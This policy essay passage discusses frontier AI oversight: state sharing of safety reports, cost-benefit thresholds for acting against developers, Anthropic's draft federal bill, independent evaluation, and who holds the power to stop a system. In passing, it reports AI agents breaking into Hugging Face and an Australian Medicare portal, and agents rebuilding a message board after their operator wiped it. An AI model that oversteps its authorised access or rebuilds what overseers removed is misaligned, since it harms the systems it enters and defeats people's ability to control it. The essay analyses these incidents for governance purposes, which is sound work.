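In September, Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) proposed that states share confidential safety reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already have. This is a natural fit for New York because the office that will receive its reports belongs to the state's Department of Financial Services (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Narayan is concerned about models that companies run internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face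 ran on such a model.

Using an existing platform saves the time and cost of building one, and financial regulators are used to handling business secrets. They also have some practice working together. In the same month, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released common guidance on examining how banks use AI. National Law Review's *CSBS Releases Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Framework for State Examiners* reports that each state can decide how much of it to adopt. The guidance is unrelated to Narayan's proposal, but participation in a shared platform would probably be just as uneven.

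Each extra recipient also increases the risk that a report will leak. According to IRMI, New York's office may consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security when it passes a report on. But it may have no control over what another state's public-records law requires. Bank regulators may also be the wrong recipients, since a description of a newly discovered software flaw would be more useful to a cybersecurity agency. Mistakes are harder to correct once they have been shared. If New York wrongly links a company to an accident and ten other states copy the entry, the company has to get eleven records corrected.

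The Center for Data Innovation's *New York's AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* (2026) argues that separate state laws create friction and pull the country away from a national approach. A sharing platform would not answer this objection, because developers would still have to report to each state. California has left room for a single federal standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the state can accept compliance with a federal rule that is substantially similar to its own or stricter. Until such a rule exists, sharing seems better than leaving each state with only part of the information.

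Sharing with foreign governments is riskier, because a report explaining how a model got round its safeguards could help a rival attack hospitals as well as help an ally defend them. Using the categories that Kolt and colleagues propose, a government could warn others about an accident without describing how the model was built. But authorities can share only what somebody has reported. OpenAI's intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal injured nobody, so New York's reporting duty might not have covered it, in which case Australia would still have depended on an email from the company.

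### How much evidence, and what appeal?

If officials wrongly name a harmless developer, it loses money and customers. If they miss a dangerous one, the public stays exposed. Suppose that acting against a dangerous developer prevents harm worth B, and that acting against a harmless one costs it C. Officials should act if the probability that the developer is dangerous exceeds

C ÷ (B + C).

Suppose B is $200 million. A confidential audit that would cost a harmless company $2 million is worthwhile if the probability is above 1 per cent. A public ban on supplying the same company might cost it $300 million over a year, and would be worthwhile only if the probability were above 60 per cent. The same evidence could therefore justify the audit but not the ban.

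A fast appeal lowers the second threshold. If losses build up evenly and a harmless company can clear its name in two months, the mistake costs $50 million, and officials can act on a probability of 20 per cent. If the appeal takes six months, they need 43 per cent. Officials who want to act early therefore have a reason to offer a quick appeal. Existing procedures are not designed for speed. A developer designated by the European Commission must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and removal from the US Entity List requires a unanimous vote.

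The formula gives alarming results when the possible harm is enormous. If B is $30 billion, even the supply ban is worthwhile at a probability of 1 per cent, and officials could restrict almost anyone. Some people who expect catastrophe from AI may accept that, but others will doubt that officials can distinguish a 1 per cent chance from a 0.1 per cent one. Officials should compare the ban with the audit as well as with doing nothing, because the audit costs far less and might settle the question. The calculation also omits harm to third parties. A country wrongly accused of hiding a project may speed up its own work, as the missile gap encouraged Soviet leaders to do.

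Anthropic has sent members of Congress a draft federal law that would let a federal judge in Washington decide whether to block a model. Only the Commerce Department could ask the judge to do so, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on the scale that the state laws call catastrophic, and the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

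Requiring a judge's approval protects companies from a hostile government. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger thezvi quotes Charlie Bullock, who notes that emergency shutdown powers are among the easiest for a president to abuse against a company he dislikes. Thezvi, however, thinks Anthropic worries more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether it can enforce them against everyone. Getting a judge's approval may also take too long, because the whole attack on Hugging Face took about three days.

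Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company wants the court to base its decision on an independent evaluator's assessment, thezvi reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. This would give the judge better evidence than the government's word, but it would not speed up the court. Lawmakers could instead allow a short emergency pause that lapses unless a judge extends it. That would prevent a president from keeping a company closed for a year without evidence, though the company could still lose a lot in a week.

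### Who checks the list?

The people best able to judge an entry often work for the company it names. The Carnegie report on California's law, which Ziosi helped to write, describes frontier companies as holding much of the relevant expertise. The companies also hold the records. After OpenAI disclosed its role at Hugging Face, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three intrusions, and later a fourth. An outsider could not have counted these intrusions or noticed that the first total was too low.

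A company may conceal what it knows or avoid finding out. Anderljung, Smith and their co-authors think outside evaluators can help with both problems, but warn that evaluators fail when they depend on the company. They cite the energy company Enron, whose auditors missed a continuing fraud partly because they were not independent of its managers. In their view, a developer must give up some control over four decisions: who the evaluators are and how they are paid, what they investigate, what they can see, and what happens to their findings.

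The METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face attack met these conditions only in part, because OpenAI had a say in the questions and supplied the evidence. A regulator can be more independent even if the industry pays for it. New York law requires developers to cover the costs of the state's office, so a company that dislikes a finding cannot respond by hiring someone else.

Employees may also know that an entry in a list of developers is wrong. California's law protects some whistleblowers, but the protections Davis Wright Tremaine describes cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing certain safety risks. An accountant who knows about undeclared chip purchases might not qualify, nor might an engineer who knows that a training run has passed 10^26 operations. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that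 late amendments narrowed the group of protected employees.

Governments need experts of their own, but they recruit from a small pool. One member of the Carnegie report's writing group has since joined the Californian office that receives developers' reports. Kolt worked on the reporting scheme while at Google DeepMind, where two co-authors were also based. This affiliation doesn't make the scheme wrong, but it is relevant when judging the rule that keeps training methods from competitors. Banning officials from joining a company on the list for a year or two after leaving government would remove one temptation, but would make experts harder to hire.

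### Thieves, prestige and incumbents

A list of developers might show thieves where to look. Kolt and colleagues warn that malicious people could intercept safety reports. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues warn that leaked details of a model's size or training methods could help someone build a similar one. Neither paper gives a case of this happening.

The danger depends on what the list contains. It is already public knowledge that OpenAI builds frontier models, so naming it in New York's register reveals little. But a public entry for a small laboratory with a dangerous biological model and poor security could help attackers find a target. A confidential register would be more useful to them than either entry if it contained everything Kolt and colleagues would send to governments, such as the locations of data centres and known flaws in training software. There is some evidence that government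 computers are not a safe place for such information, since an OpenAI agent got into non-public Medicare files and Services Australia apparently did not notice.

Being on a list could also bring prestige. If investors see a place on a register of powerful developers as a sign of success, a company might train a larger model to qualify. The evidence is indirect. The 2020 survey of AGI projects set aside some that may have used the term only to attract attention, and Nvidia's customers like to announce their largest installations. Some developers evidently want to look powerful, but neither example shows that an official list has made anyone build a more dangerous model. Officials could reduce the risk with little effort by listing companies alphabetically and not publishing their compute totals.

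The third worry is that large companies will shape the rules to suit themselves, and there is some evidence that they influence AI laws. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that technology industry lobbying weakened California's law before it passed. CSIS describes the growing agreement on frontier rules as a "complex coevolution" between governments and companies.

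These examples offer less evidence that incumbents have set the thresholds to their own advantage. Anthropic's proposed framework would cover developers of very large models whose annual revenue from AI is above $500 million, or whose annual spending on AI research is above $1 billion. Those thresholds would place the duties on the largest companies and spare small rivals. Brookings sees a similar intention in California's law, to address society-wide risks without burdening the wider industry. Anthropic's spending test would also cover a company that keeps its best model to itself, which the state laws can miss.

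An incumbent could gain more from weak duties than from a convenient threshold, so a company can appear on the right list and still benefit from the rules attached to it. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Ketan Ramakrishnan, who proposed a $1 billion spending test with Ball, called the draft "astonishingly bad". Cimino has said that Anthropic plans to revise the part on state laws so that states keep an important role in some areas.

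### Control beyond the developer

Even a correct list may not identify who can stop a dangerous project. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that different groups hold the power to build AI, to check it and to stop it. Companies build models and decide what to do with them, while outside evaluators can warn but not stop anything. Investors could demand caution but more often reward speed, and governments can regulate only within their borders.

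Financial commitments can make it hard for a developer to stop even when its leaders want to. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these agreements run for years, so an official who asks the company to slow down is also asking it to disappoint suppliers and investors who may not be on the list.

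Some of those other parties could act faster than the developer. Anthropic and OpenAI are both customers of other companies at some large data centres. In an emergency, the data centre's operator might be able to cut off the computers without waiting for the developer's consent. New York's register records owners, and New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a new filing whenever a frontier model changes owners. So far, the state has not asked for details of lenders or suppliers of computing power.

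*Who Can Say No?* proposes that every builder, funder, regulator and user of frontier systems answer three questions in public. Who inside the organisation can stop a system, and who answers for letting it continue? Who outside checks that decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than people can check it? An adequate answer would include a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and evidence that somebody has used or tested the power to stop a system.

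Knowing who had the authority to stop the test would have been useful at OpenAI on 27 June, when on-call staff knew which agents were misbehaving but advised that the test could continue. It is not clear from the public account who could have overruled them. But that authority helps only if the stop works. After OpenAI wiped the agents' message board and rebuilt the service they had been using, the agents created a new board within days of the tests restarting.

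A longer list could weaken responsibility, because if investors, suppliers and ministers all share control, each can blame the others. The developer still chose to train the model, and the experts in the Delphi survey gave developers some of the highest ratings for responsibility. These are good reasons to keep the developer's name at the top, but the list should still include a data centre operator who could intervene.

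Naming an individual could also create a scapegoat. Rosenbacke and colleagues answer that reviewers should judge the person's decision by what they knew and how they treated warnings, so that a reasonable choice with a bad outcome would be defensible. That standard will be hard to maintain after a disaster, when the public knows how the decision turned out.

The paper calls only for publication now, because one laboratory can publish alone without revealing what its models can do. Rosenbacke and colleagues support this with a study of fifty older safeguards, which found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. However, examples such as football referees and halts in stock trading are rules that lasted, and a fair test would also count the single rules that nobody copied. The least careful developers can decline to answer, and a covert project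 certainly will. Officials may be able to reach only the covert project's landlord or electricity company.
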